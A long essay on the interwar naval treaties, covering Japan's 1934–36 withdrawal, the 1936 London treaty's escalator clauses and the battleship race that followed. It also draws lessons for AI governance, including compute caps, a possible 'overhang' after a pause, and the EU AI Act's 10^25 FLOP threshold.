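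The Japanese staff held that an attacker needed 1.5 ships for every one of the defender's. By that rule, parity would have made an American attack across the Pacific hopeless, but Japan already came close to that position at 70 per cent. Parity would also have allowed Japan to attack. In June 1935 Britain had agreed that Germany could build up to 35 per cent of British naval strength, or about five capital ships to Britain's fifteen. If Britain kept five ships at home to match Germany's, it could send ten to Asia. Those ten would outnumber Japan's nine under the old ratio, but under a common limit of fifteen, Japan would outnumber them by 1.5 to 1, the ratio its staff thought an attacker needed.

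Norman Davis, who led the American delegation at the formal conference that followed, replied with the same kind of reasoning. On 15 January 1936, he argued in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* that equal navies would not give countries equal security. A country's safety also depended on its army, air force and fortifications, its distance from other powers, and the territory and sea routes it had to protect. Some of these could change, he said, but "it is not possible to change geography". He added that a common upper limit was itself a ratio, set at parity. The United States offered instead to cut all the fleets in proportion.

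Davis's argument had merit, but it favoured the status quo. Every power could list special needs, and the Americans were in effect judging their own. The Japanese reasonably replied that ships and aircraft had gained so much range and striking power since 1922 that the width of the Pacific no longer protected Japan as it had when Tomosaburō accepted 60 per cent. If so, the old ratio gave Japan less security than before, but this was an argument for a somewhat higher ratio, not for equality.

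Davis also refused to divide ships into offensive and defensive types, because the difference depended on how a navy used them. He had a point here too, since Japan's list of offensive ships covered the ones an American fleet would need to cross the Pacific, while Japan's own defence would rely heavily on submarines and destroyers.

Britain's dominions mostly took the same side. At the conference, New Zealand's delegate said that no system based on the common upper limit could make his country secure, and Canada, South Africa and India also opposed it, according to Papers Past. The Irish delegate gave no opinion on the plan's merits but asked what would happen if every member of the British Commonwealth claimed the same right, since the Irish Free State would then be entitled to a navy as large as Britain's.

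By then, compromise was politically dangerous for both sides. Ōsumi had just retired officers for supporting a lower figure, so no Japanese delegate could return with such a deal. Roosevelt would have had to ask the Senate to approve a larger Japanese navy three years after Japan had taken Manchuria from China. British officials complained that the Japanese delegates had come with very narrow instructions, according to Papers Past's *Japan's Withdrawal*. The Ashburton Guardian's *Japan Remaining* (1936) cites a report in the Tokyo newspaper Asahi Shimbun that the foreign ministry wanted to continue the talks while naval spokesmen demanded an early end to them.

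### Notice and walkout

The Washington treaty gave a dissatisfied power two ways to seek change, one of which was a conference under Article XXI. The same article promised a review of technical developments after eight years. That period ended in August 1931, but no separate review took place because the British had included the subject in their invitation to the London conference of 1930. The delegates in London spent most of their time on cruisers and left the battleship ratio unchanged.

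A conference under Article XXI could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement, so Japan could not use it to force a change in the ratio. But Article XXIII, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, let any one power end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice, though the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936. All five powers had to meet within a year of the notice.

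On 19 December 1934, Japan's Privy Council approved the notice ending the Washington Treaty. The Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reported that naval headquarters joyfully sent the news by wireless to squadrons and bases. Ambassador Saito delivered the notice in Washington on 29 December, two days before the deadline for giving notice if the treaty was to end in 1936. His covering note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, said that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. He promised that Japan had no intention of expanding its navy.

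Japan acted within its rights. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), Hull regretted the decision but acknowledged that any nation could decline to renew a treaty. The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) called Japan's claim to be acting for peace and disarmament "disingenuous to the point of hypocrisy", because the conference that the treaty required could have agreed on lower limits anyway.

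That conference opened in London on 9 December 1935. The Japanese delegation, under Admiral Nagano Osami, proposed the common upper limit again on 15 January 1936 and withdrew the same day after the other delegations rejected it. Few people were alarmed. The Los Angeles Times wrote, "So now for a naval race!"

The Washington and London treaties' limits on total tonnage and ship size lapsed on 31 December 1936. The freeze on Pacific bases, Japan's main gain in return for accepting the 60 per cent ratio, lapsed with them. Only the London treaty's rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships had no end date.

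### Why Japan left

Japanese officers most often gave resentment of the ratio as the reason for leaving. Kanji had argued since 1921 that a sovereign state had a right to parity, and Japan's 1934 demand for parity went well beyond the 70 per cent ratio that the staff's battle calculations could justify. The U.S. Naval Institute history argues more broadly that years of bargaining had led countries to judge their status, as well as their safety, by their navies.

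Pride was only part of the reason the talks failed, as Japan's navy also wanted freedom to build. In November 1934 the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, explored a formula that would have recognised Japan's equal status in principle, while each power declared a building programme that kept its fleet near its existing strength. This gave Japan a chance to gain recognition, but its ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, told Simon that Japan would not accept "shadow without substance", according to a U.S. State Department record.

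Manchuria is a better explanation of why nobody stopped the navy. The army seized the territory in September 1931 without the cabinet's approval. The League of Nations refused to recognise the state that Japan set up there, and in March 1933 Japan announced it would leave the League. Tomosaburō's case for the ratio had rested on cooperation with Britain and America, and after Manchuria there was much less cooperation to protect. Uchida Kōsai had warned as foreign minister in 1921 that Japan must not be isolated, and he was foreign minister again when Japan gave notice to the League.

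The seizure also broke the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922, in which Japan and seven other states had promised China that they would respect its territory. In a telegram held by the U.S. State Department, Davis privately advised against blaming Japan for ending the naval treaty, which it had a legal right to do. He wrote that "the illegal thing she did" was to violate the agreement on China.

The Manchurian crisis does not fully explain Japan's withdrawal, because the navy's campaign against the treaties began earlier. Kanji had formed his faction in the 1920s, and he nearly defeated the London treaty a year before the army invaded Manchuria. The crisis probably turned a strong minority position into government policy. The murder of Inukai in 1932 also helped, by showing politicians the risk of opposing the officers. The U.S. Naval Institute history attributes some of this fear to a barely averted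 military coup, but the large army mutiny in Tokyo came on 26 February 1936, six weeks after Japan walked out of the naval talks.

Japan's finances also affected its decision to leave. In a 1921 speech, the prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, welcomed the Washington conference because it would let Japan reduce military spending and leave "a little surplus for the future" (quoted in Maurer and Maurer, 2023, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*). Ten years later, as finance minister during the Depression, he borrowed heavily to revive the economy, and some of the money went on arms. The economy recovered quickly, which made the financial case for naval limits much weaker. Takahashi later tried to restrain military spending, and the mutineers of February 1936 killed him.

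The navy also had to compete with the army for funds, and Manchuria had given the army a war and strong public support. A naval race with the United States would give the navy an equally strong claim to funds. Asada stresses rivalries within the navy, between its factions and between its ministry and its staff. But his *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006) offers some support for the budget explanation. The U.S. Naval Institute history cites it as evidence that generals as well as diplomats warned the admirals against provoking an arms race, and the generals had a financial interest in giving that advice. This evidence is indirect, however, and the admirals may also have sincerely believed in the American threat.

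In October 1933 Commander Ishikawa Shingo, a staff officer close to Kanji, gave the Fleet faction a plan that relied on new technology. Japan would leave the treaties and build a few battleships far larger than any afloat. American battleships used the Panama Canal, whose locks were 110 feet wide, to move between the Atlantic and the Pacific. Japanese designers reasoned that a ship with guns of about 18 inches would be too wide for the locks, so the United States would have to accept smaller guns or do without the canal. The treaty limits of 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns ruled out such ships, whatever Japan's ratio.

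A change in Japan's position supports this explanation. At the Geneva disarmament conference, which opened in 1932, Nagano had asked the powers to reduce the largest naval gun to 14 inches, according to Time's *Japanese Plan*. When Britain and the United States asked Japan to accept that limit in 1937, it refused. By then its navy had designed a battleship with 18.1-inch guns.

American shipbuilding explains the timing of Japan's exit. Under the London treaty, Japan's heavy-cruiser strength would peak in 1935 at about 72 per cent of America's, because the United States had agreed to delay its last three ships. As those ships entered service, the figure would fall to about 68 per cent in 1936, 64 in 1937 and 60 in 1938. In 1934 Roosevelt also persuaded Congress to authorise more than a hundred ships over eight years, enough to bring the navy up to its treaty limits. Until then Japan had benefited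 from America's failure to build up to those limits. The Japanese spokesman in 1936 admitted that the programme was "causing uneasiness in Japan", although the treaties allowed every ship in it.

Maurer and Maurer argue that Japan's naval leaders decided American wealth would matter little if Americans lacked the will to spend it on ships. This is hard to reconcile with fear of Roosevelt's programme, but the leaders could have held both beliefs. A large American fleet built under the treaty would fix Japan in second place, while Japan might win a race if Congress lost interest.

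Japan gave notice almost six months before Britain and Germany signed their naval agreement on 18 June 1935, so the agreement can't have caused Japan's decision. But it made the treaty system harder to renew. It allowed Germany 35 per cent of Britain's 525,000 tons, or 183,750 tons, which was more than the 175,000 tons allowed to France, and Britain had not consulted France. The building pause was already ending in Europe. Italy had begun two battleships in 1934, and France began *Richelieu* in 1935. Even if Japan had stayed, the powers would have needed new terms for Europe.

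The Fleet faction's control of the navy was the most important of these causes, because it made equality the only offer that Japanese delegates could accept. The faction might have failed again, as in 1930, if Manchuria and the murders in Tokyo had not weakened its opponents. The Japanese had objected far more to their rank in the ratio than to the Washington treaty's rigidity. Davis told the Senate that this rigidity had led Japan to denounce the treaty, but he was recommending a looser one at the time.

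### The treaty of 1936

The United States, Britain and France stayed in London and signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936. Italy refused to sign at first. The treaty set no totals for any navy, because only Britain and the United States had been willing to continue the ratios. It kept limits on individual ships and added an exchange of information.

The limits in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* were strict on paper. Battleships could weigh up to 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 14 inches, and aircraft carriers could weigh up to 23,000 tons, down from 27,000. Having learned from the treaty cruiser, the negotiators stopped the building of heavy cruisers until 1943 and limited new light cruisers to 8,000 tons. They also banned new battleships of between 10,000 and 17,500 tons, so that nobody could build an oversized cruiser and call it a battleship.

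Each government had to announce its building programme every year, and to give a ship's size, speed and guns at least four months before laying the keel. The Washington treaty had required much less disclosure. A rival would have time to respond before construction began, which might make governments less likely to build ships in response to rumours.

No limit on ship size could hold if Japan ignored it, so the 1936 London treaty contained several escalator clauses, which let the parties exceed its limits in certain circumstances. The 14-inch gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers failed to accept it by 1 April 1937. Under Article 25, if a country outside the treaty built or authorised a ship above the limits, any party could announce that it would exceed them too. The parties then had three months to agree on how far to go. A separate clause let a party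 resume building larger cruisers if another country's cruisers threatened its security.

Japan did not accept the 14-inch limit, so the maximum went back to 16 inches. The treaty did not come into force until July 1937, so the 14-inch limit never legally bound anyone. It still affected Britain, which had wanted it most. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, the Admiralty had to order guns for its next battleships by late 1936, before Japan had given an answer. All five ships of the *King George V* class therefore carried 14-inch guns. The United States was on a later schedule and could change its *North Carolina* class from 14-inch to 16-inch guns.

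The size limit lasted slightly longer. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons, and Japan declined to say. On 31 March the three opened talks under the escalator clause. The Americans wanted a new limit of at least 45,000 tons. The British wanted about 40,000, partly because a 45,000-ton ship that met their requirements would be too wide for their home dockyards. On 30 June the parties settled on 45,000 tons, replacing the 35,000-ton limit that had been in force under the new treaty for eleven months.

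The three governments still didn't know what Japan was building. British and American officials believed its new ships would weigh at least 43,000 tons, but the real figure was about 64,000. An escalator clause makes it easier to sign a treaty that a rival has rejected, because it protects a party from being left behind. But it also means that one secretive country outside the treaty can loosen the limit for everybody. A cap on training compute with the same clause would be vulnerable to a single large state that stayed out and concealed its training runs.

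### The ships built after 1936

Britain laid down *King George V* and her sister *Prince of Wales* on 1 January 1937, the first day after the old limits expired. The table shows how quickly battleships grew.

| Class | Navy | First ship begun | Standard displacement | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *King George V* | Britain | January 1937 | 35,000 tons (design) | ten 14-inch |
| *North Carolina* | United States | October 1937 | 35,000 tons (design) | nine 16-inch |
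| *Yamato* | Japan | November 1937 | about 64,000 tons | nine 18.1-inch |
| *Lion* | Britain | June 1939 | about 40,550 tons (design) | nine 16-inch |
| *South Dakota* | United States | July 1939 | 35,000 tons (design) | nine 16-inch |
| *Iowa* | United States | June 1940 | 45,000 tons (design) | nine 16-inch |

Britain stopped work on the *Lion* class after war broke out and never finished any of the ships. Navy General Board puts *Yamato* at more than 69,000 tons standard, but that figure is close to her weight with most of her fuel on board.

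Japan's 1937 building programme included the sister battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi* and two large aircraft carriers, *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku*. The navy hid *Yamato* behind screens at the Kure dockyard and kept the size of her guns secret throughout the war. This secrecy protected the plan to surprise the Americans but also encouraged them to assume the worst.

The American response was slow at first. Maurer and Maurer say that Roosevelt kept trying to draw Japan back into negotiation by holding down American building, even after the walkout. The 1934 programme did expand the fleet, but only to the old treaty limits. He asked Congress to go beyond them in 1938, after Japan had invaded the rest of China. The act of May 1938 raised authorised tonnage about a fifth above the treaty totals, which Congress was still using as its starting point. In July 1940, a month after France fell to Germany,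 Congress passed the far larger Two-Ocean Navy Act.

| Class of ship | Added by the act of May 1938 | Added by the act of July 1940 | Japan's former treaty total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 105,000 tons | 385,000 tons | 315,000 tons |
| Aircraft carriers | 40,000 tons | 200,000 tons | 81,000 tons |
| Cruisers | 68,754 tons | 420,000 tons | 208,850 tons |
| Destroyers | 38,000 tons | 250,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
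| Submarines | 13,658 tons | 70,000 tons | 52,700 tons |
| Total | 265,412 tons | 1,325,000 tons | 763,050 tons |

The act of 1940 alone authorised 1.7 times as much tonnage as the treaties had allowed Japan for its entire fleet. Congress was responding to Germany as well as Japan, so Japan's withdrawal from the treaties was only one cause of the act. Still, Tomosaburō had predicted such a programme if Japan removed the limit on American ships. The United States eventually finished ten new battleships with a combined design displacement of 390,000 tons. Japan finished two, at about 128,000 tons, which was roughly a third of the American figure, compared with 60 per cent under the treaty ratio.

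Stephen Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974) says the naval race that ended with the Japanese attack began with the failure of the London conference. The American programme is the strongest evidence connecting the race to the attack. Its ships would take years to build, and Japan had an advantage in the Pacific until they were ready. In September 1941 the Japanese government considered a paper, which Costlow quotes, warning that American naval power would surpass Japan's "after next autumn". The paper concluded that if Japan waited, it would eventually have to surrender without a fight.

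## Did the naval limits leave their signatories better off?

The naval treaties did not prevent a Pacific war, but the five governments also wanted to spend less money, build fewer battleships, and have some assurance that a rival could not get ahead by cheating or by leaving. Cheating gained Japan and Italy very little. It is harder to judge whether the treaties reduced spending and building, because the navies might have shrunk without them. It is also harder to judge how well they protected the signatories against a rival leaving, because Japan left and later attacked the United States and Britain.

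### Ships and money

Under the final treaty, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). The total, nearly 1.8 million tons, was about 95 per cent of what Hughes had proposed on the conference's opening day. Much of the tonnage given up, including most of the American share, had never been to sea.

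Total fleet tonnage changed less evenly across the navies. The table gives the tonnage of each navy's fighting ships, from battleships down to submarines, as a minister reported it to the House of Commons (Hansard).

| Navy | November 1918 | January 1930 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 2,566,000 tons | 1,253,000 tons | −51% |
| United States | 1,100,000 tons | 1,204,000 tons | +10% |
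| Japan | 661,000 tons | 807,000 tons | +22% |
| France | 670,000 tons | 496,000 tons | −26% |
| Italy | 380,000 tons | 311,000 tons | −18% |
| All five | 5,375,000 tons | 4,071,000 tons | −24% |

Britain's cut was slightly larger than the net reduction for all five navies. The Royal Navy had ended the war with hundreds of ships it no longer needed, and it would have scrapped many of them without the treaty. The American fleet grew because the yards kept finishing wartime destroyers after the armistice. Japan's fleet rose from 60 to 67 per cent of the American one, close to the share Katō Kanji had demanded, although the treaty limited its battleships to 60 per cent.

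Spending also fell, but mostly before the treaty. The British figures below, for total spending and for new ships, come from Hansard. The new-ship figures from 1921 onwards come from a different answer than the totals, and the 1913 new-ship figure comes from that year's estimates.

| Year | Total British naval spending | Spending on new ships |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | £48.7 million | £17.5 million |
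| 1919 | £154.1 million | not given |
| 1921 | £76.0 million | £5.0 million |
| 1922 | £57.5 million | £3.7 million |
| 1923 | £54.1 million | £5.5 million |
| 1927 | £58.1 million | £11.2 million |
| 1930 | £52.3 million | £6.3 million |

Britain's annual naval spending fell by £100 million between 1919 and 1923, with £78 million of the fall coming by 1921. Spending then stayed between about £50 million and £60 million until 1934. Spending on new ships tripled between 1922 and 1927 as Britain built *Nelson*, *Rodney* and its treaty cruisers. But Britain still spent less on new ships in 1927 than it had in any year from 1910 to 1914, even though ships had become more expensive.

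Japan had also begun to cut before it signed. The New Zealand Times' *Japanese Finance* (1921) reported that a draft budget in October 1921 gave the navy 32 per cent of national spending, and that the government admitted it might not be able to raise the money. In November, during the conference, the government reduced the navy's budget for the coming year from 479 million yen to 394 million. By 1924–25 the navy's share of national spending was about 15 per cent, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1925), though this was still twice the British share. Japan's share was about the same in 1931, but by 1936, with the limits still in force, it had risen to more than 25 per cent.

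The treaty therefore did little to start the spending cuts. It probably did more to keep spending low afterwards, since without it Britain and Japan would have had to pay for new battleships or fall behind.

### The case for the treaties

Historians today generally agree that the limits reduced defence spending and promoted international harmony while they lasted, but did not stop naval officers from competing, according to the U.S. Naval Institute history. Naval historian John Jordan doesn't think the treaty was disastrous for any of the five countries, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of his study of the fleets.

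Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, explains the treaties' changing fortunes by distinguishing arms limits negotiated as part of a wider political settlement from technical limits negotiated alone. The Washington conference combined ship limits with a wider settlement that ended Britain's alliance with Japan, which the Americans distrusted, and included agreements on China and the Pacific islands. The Geneva conference of 1927 dealt only with ships and failed. But the London conference of 1930 also dealt mainly with ships and still produced a treaty, so a wider settlement may be more necessary for keeping an agreement than for reaching one.

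The settlement made Japan and the United States safer from each other. Arthur Tiedemann, a diplomatic historian quoted by Arms Control Wonk, concluded that the treaty secured both countries' home territories and left Japan in unchallengeable control of East Asian waters. China, which had no part in the naval bargain, bore much of the resulting harm.

Hoffman makes the best military argument for the treaties. He thinks that without them Japan would have built more, while the Western navies would have been no bigger because voters and legislatures did not want to pay. Japanese naval construction fell to its lowest level since the war in 1930 and 1931, when a liberal government was enforcing the limits and cutting spending. If he is right, the treaties mainly restrained the country that most wanted to build.

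The naval historian John Kuehn argues in *Agents of Innovation* (2008), which the U.S. Naval Institute history summarises, that treaty limits and small budgets made American admirals more inventive. Because they could not count on fortified bases in the western Pacific, they worked on longer-range submarines, carrier aviation and better ways to supply a distant fleet. But he also thinks the limits made British admirals more conservative, and that the fight over ratios led the Japanese to focus too much on one decisive battle and too little on protecting merchant ships from submarines. If the same treaties had such different effects, they cannot have been the main cause of American inventiveness. The ban on new bases is a more likely cause, since it created a problem that the Americans had to solve and the British, with Singapore, did not.

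People who had lived through the Second World War disagreed far more sharply. Samuel Eliot Morison, an admiral who wrote the best-known history of the US Navy in the war, thought the Navy would have been better prepared if the United States had never signed a naval treaty. Many Japanese concluded that their country had prospered under the limits and might have avoided war if its politicians had stood up to the admirals.

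### Costlow's five lessons

Costlow draws five lessons from the treaty, most of them unfavourable. He argues that arms control usually ratifies cuts governments have already decided to make, and that a state's capacity to build weapons matters as well as the weapons it has. He also argues that agreements rarely improve relations between hostile powers and that they shift competition to whatever they leave out. His last lesson is that agreements create expectations that restrain governments more than the text requires, which can weaken deterrence.

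There is good evidence that the treaty ratified decisions governments had already made. In 1919 the British cabinet told the armed forces to plan on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. When Katō Tomosaburō heard about the American invitation, he said there was "no chance of building an eight-eight fleet" and that he wanted to scrap the plan. But he still needed an opportunity to do so. Japanese yards kept working on new ships while the delegates talked, and Harding was threatening a naval race if the talks failed. Each government wanted to make cuts but did not want to be the only one, and the treaty committed them all to cutting.

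Costlow's point about building capacity is the most useful of the five. Austen Chamberlain, the British finance minister, said the United States "would outstrip us in the race", and Japanese admirals told Tomosaburō that it would outstrip Japan too. Both governments made concessions because of ships the United States had not yet built.

His claim about political relations is true of Japan and the United States, but less clearly true of Britain and the United States, which quarrelled badly in 1927 and compromised in 1930. He is also largely right that competition moved elsewhere. Asada writes that Japan went on to lead the world in heavy-cruiser design and intended its cruisers as substitutes for battleships, although Hughes had claimed that the treaty "absolutely ends" the naval race. The cruisers were much cheaper than battleships, however, so the shift did not cancel the savings.

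The first and last of these lessons are hard to reconcile. If the treaty only confirmed cuts that governments already wanted, it cannot also have prevented much building. Costlow could reply that politicians wanted the cuts in 1922 and the treaty kept them in place after conditions changed. American shipbuilding in the late 1920s and the 1930s provides a way to test that claim.

### Treaty, Congress or Depression?

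Costlow says Congress was reluctant to pay for warships because it expected later agreements to limit or scrap them. He relies on Robert Gordon Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), a critical history of American policy. The U.S. Naval Institute history also suggests that hopes of another conference may explain why Congress at first funded only two of the eight heavy cruisers it had authorised.

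Hoffman blames Congress. Before the conference, it had rejected Wilson's second building programme, slowed the first, and cut spending on sailors below what the navy needed to man its existing ships. From 1923 to 1932 it authorised only one aircraft carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, fewer than the treaties allowed. The treaty also let the United States fortify Hawaii, but the government spent almost nothing on doing so. Henry Stimson, who negotiated the 1930 treaty, later wrote that "Congress and the President, supported by the public" had prevented naval building.

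The Depression helps explain why the United States built so few warships only from 1930 onwards, since the American economy was growing in the 1920s. President Herbert Hoover requested no new ships during his term, and Congress provided no construction money for 1932 or 1933. When Franklin Roosevelt wanted to start building in 1933, he had to use funds meant for economic recovery.

The timing of American cruiser orders gives Costlow some support. Congress authorised fifteen heavy cruisers early in 1929, after the Geneva conference had failed and another agreement looked unlikely. Building slowed again after the London treaty, although the Depression had also begun by then. Hope of a new agreement probably delayed some American ships in the mid-1920s.

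Japan is the best evidence against a larger effect. It signed the same treaties and expected the same conferences, but by 1936 it had nearly filled its carrier allowance, with 79,000 tons out of 81,000. The treaties did not stop a government from building up to the limit if it wanted to. In the United States, the treaties may have helped Roosevelt expand the navy, because his 1934 programme asked Congress to build up to totals it had already accepted.

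By 1936 the carrier limit had started to restrict the Americans as well. They had built little before 1934 because of Congress and the Depression, but that year they began *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, of about 20,000 tons each. These two and their three earlier carriers took up about 120,000 of the permitted 135,000 tons, so the navy made its next carrier, *Wasp*, smaller to fit into the remaining 15,000 tons or so.

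John Maurer, who co-wrote the 2023 article on three-way arms competition, blames later decisions. In a passage that Costlow quotes, he says British and American leaders committed "a serious strategic blunder" in the 1930s by trying to preserve the Washington system instead of treating its end as a signal to rearm. Kaufman similarly argues that American restraint "may have tempted the Imperial Navy to engage in an unrestricted naval race".

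American carrier building supports Maurer's view. No treaty limited total carrier tonnage after December 1936, but Congress did not authorise another carrier, *Hornet*, until 1938, according to Somogyi and Blanton. *Yorktown* had taken a little over three years to build, so carriers begun in early 1937 could have been at sea in 1940. But planners were still working to the old totals out of habit, and *Hornet* did not enter service until October 1941.

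It is less certain that earlier rearmament would have prevented the war. Roosevelt's 1934 programme had already made Japan uneasy, so more American ships could have hardened its position. The American oil embargo of summer 1941 also gave Japan a deadline that had little to do with fleets. But ships already at sea would have deterred Japan more than the ships due in 1943, which gave it a reason to attack before they arrived.

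### What Japan gained by leaving

*AI Dialogue with China*, which the American think tank R Street published in May 2026 before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, uses the naval treaty as a warning. It argues that when Japan withdrew in 1934 and began unrestricted construction, the other signatories had already organised their navies around limits Japan no longer recognised. In R Street's view, the treaty had "reorganized the competition in a way that favored the party willing to defect".

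Japan's rivals had two years' warning that it would leave the treaty, which makes its exit hard to describe as a surprise breakout. Japan gave notice in December 1934, stayed bound until the end of 1936, and laid down *Yamato* in November 1937. Its rivals did little with the warning. The limits on total tonnage ended for all five powers on the same day. The United States, Britain and France were still bound by limits on ship size, but those came from a new treaty they had chosen to sign without Japan, and its escalator clause let them respond to larger Japanese ships. The old treaty had not held the Americans back much either, since for most of its life they built less than it allowed.

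R Street is right that Japan gained something by leaving the treaty. It could design *Yamato* in secret from 1934 while the other signatories planned ships of 35,000 tons. It also built two carriers, *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku*, which Somogyi and Blanton put at 25,000 tons each. Both were within the treaty's limit for a single carrier, but together they would have taken Japan far over its limit on total carrier tonnage. Leaving the treaty therefore gave Japan two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor.

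The battleships were a much worse investment, because they did very little for their cost. *Yamato* entered service a week after Pearl Harbor. It shelled American escort carriers and destroyers off the Philippines in October 1944, so Hoffman is not quite right that neither *Yamato* nor its sister ship *Musashi* ever fired on an Allied warship.

American industry outweighed these gains because the treaties had limited ships but not shipyards. By 1939, according to Hoffman, the United States had more warships under construction than Japan. *Yamato*'s yard could not simply build more, since Japan was already short of steel and fighting in China. American yards expanded quickly. In the table *Naval Ship Production, 1929-1941*, the Boston Navy Yard's entry rises from one destroyer in the early 1930s to eighteen in 1941.

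American shipbuilding capacity could not help in battle until the yards delivered the ships. Congress passed its largest naval building programme in July 1940, and *Essex*, the first of a new class of large carriers, did not enter service until the last day of 1942. In the meantime Japan had an advantage that its leaders expected to lose. Maurer and Maurer describe the attack on Pearl Harbor as a leap through a "window of opportunity".

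Japan gained a temporary advantage by leaving the treaty, but had to start a war to use it. A richer country that left such an agreement might have kept its lead.

### Did the pause produce an overhang?

Some opponents of a pause in AI development worry about an "overhang". If governments banned the training of more capable models for five years while chips kept improving, developers could use much more computation than before as soon as the ban ended. Progress might then be faster and harder to control than if it had never stopped.

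One researcher searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for similar episodes, in which an outside event stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and rapid catch-up followed. He found only one close match, the land speed record. It hardly moved for years after 1939, then rose quickly once drivers could fit cars with jet engines developed for aircraft.

In a 2023 online discussion of his results, a commenter suggested the Washington treaty as another example. American naval tonnage had risen from about 2 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. The commenter calculated that the American carrier force had grown more than eightfold, counting each small escort carrier as 30 per cent of a large one. Aircraft had improved throughout the treaty years, so when the Americans built carriers in large numbers, they had much better planes for them.

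The researcher then examined a dataset of naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011. It appeared to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He decided not to rely on it after talking to the person who writes Naval Gazing. The data mixed warships with supply ships, and active ships with ships in reserve. Some totals seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten, and he could not find another dataset for the period that was accurate to within a factor of two.

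Better figures would not have settled the question because, as the researcher pointed out, a navy's total tonnage depends mostly on the share of its income a country spends on ships, which rises when the country expects a war. Another participant argued that without the war, the United States would never have had more than thirty large carriers in 1945, whatever the treaties had allowed. The growth in American tonnage is therefore evidence of mobilisation, and would probably have been much the same after twenty years of steady building.

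An overhang is a jump in what a technology can do, so the quality of the first ships built after the pause is a better test. The new American battleships had far more powerful engines and heavier shells than *Nelson*. But the navy had already tried high-pressure steam in destroyers, and it had practised with carriers since the 1920s. The treaty stopped the building of battleships but not the work on their parts, so there was some overhang in battleship design, though the ships that remained legal made it less sudden.

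### Without a treaty

Hoffman estimates that without an agreement Japan would have had 55 per cent of American capital-ship strength, close to the 60 per cent it accepted. The ratio could have been much higher or lower, depending on how many unfinished ships each country paid to complete. The table uses the tonnages in Hughes's plan, counting *Mutsu* as finished and assuming that neither navy scrapped its older ships.

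| | United States finishes none | United States finishes the three most advanced battleships | United States finishes all fifteen ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan finishes none | 68% | 60% | 37% |
| Japan finishes the four ships it had begun | 91% | 80% | 49% |

Without the treaty, Japan would have done best if Congress had lost interest in building ships while Japan's parliament kept funding them. The parliament's support was unlikely to last, given the strain on Japan's budget and the 1923 earthquake, which wrecked one of the four ships. The United States would probably have finished the three battleships closest to completion and, slowly, a few of the others. Japan might have completed two or three of its own, which would have left it with between 50 and 70 per cent of American strength. The 60 per cent that Katō Tomosaburō accepted was near the middle of that range and cost far less.

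Britain had the most to lose from a race. According to *British Naval Policy*, it planned to build four battlecruisers and then four battleships. The battlecruisers alone would have cost about £28 million more than *Nelson* and *Rodney* did, or £7 million a year for four years, which was an eighth of the naval budget. The battleships would have added to that. Without these ships, Britain would have fallen behind the United States in modern ships. The treaty gave Britain equality with a richer country at a price it could afford, so Britain was the clearest beneficiary in the 1920s.

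The treaty's limits would have made little difference to France and Italy at first, since neither began even the new battleships it was allowed to build in the 1920s.

The Americans gave up the most, since they could have had the strongest fleet in the world if Congress had paid for it. In return they avoided the cost of finishing up to eleven more capital ships, all designed before anyone knew what aircraft could do. Without the treaty, the Depression would probably have stopped a race anyway. But all three large navies would have entered the 1930s with more battleships from around 1920, and the United States and Japan would probably have had fewer large carriers.

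## What limits on AI compute exist or have been proposed, and how would they be checked?

No treaty limits how much compute a developer may use to train an AI model, and the main AI laws now in force set compute thresholds rather than caps. In January 2025 the United States drew up quotas on AI chips for most of the world, then withdrew them before companies had to comply. Compute caps exist only in draft treaties that no government has signed.

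### Thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act places its heavier duties on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. At the speed in the Commission's worked example, 10,000 H100s would pass that threshold in about 24 days. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, work to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. It may argue that its model is less capable than the training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as models above it.

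The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No government had such powers over another in 1922, so none could fine Italy for building a cruiser heavier than the treaty allowed.

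The Commission must also amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary, but apparently has not yet done so. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In early September, the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave the threshold as 10²⁵.

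The naval powers had to wait eight years for a review of their treaty, and then held no separate conference for it. The Commission can change its figure without a conference but has not done so in three years.

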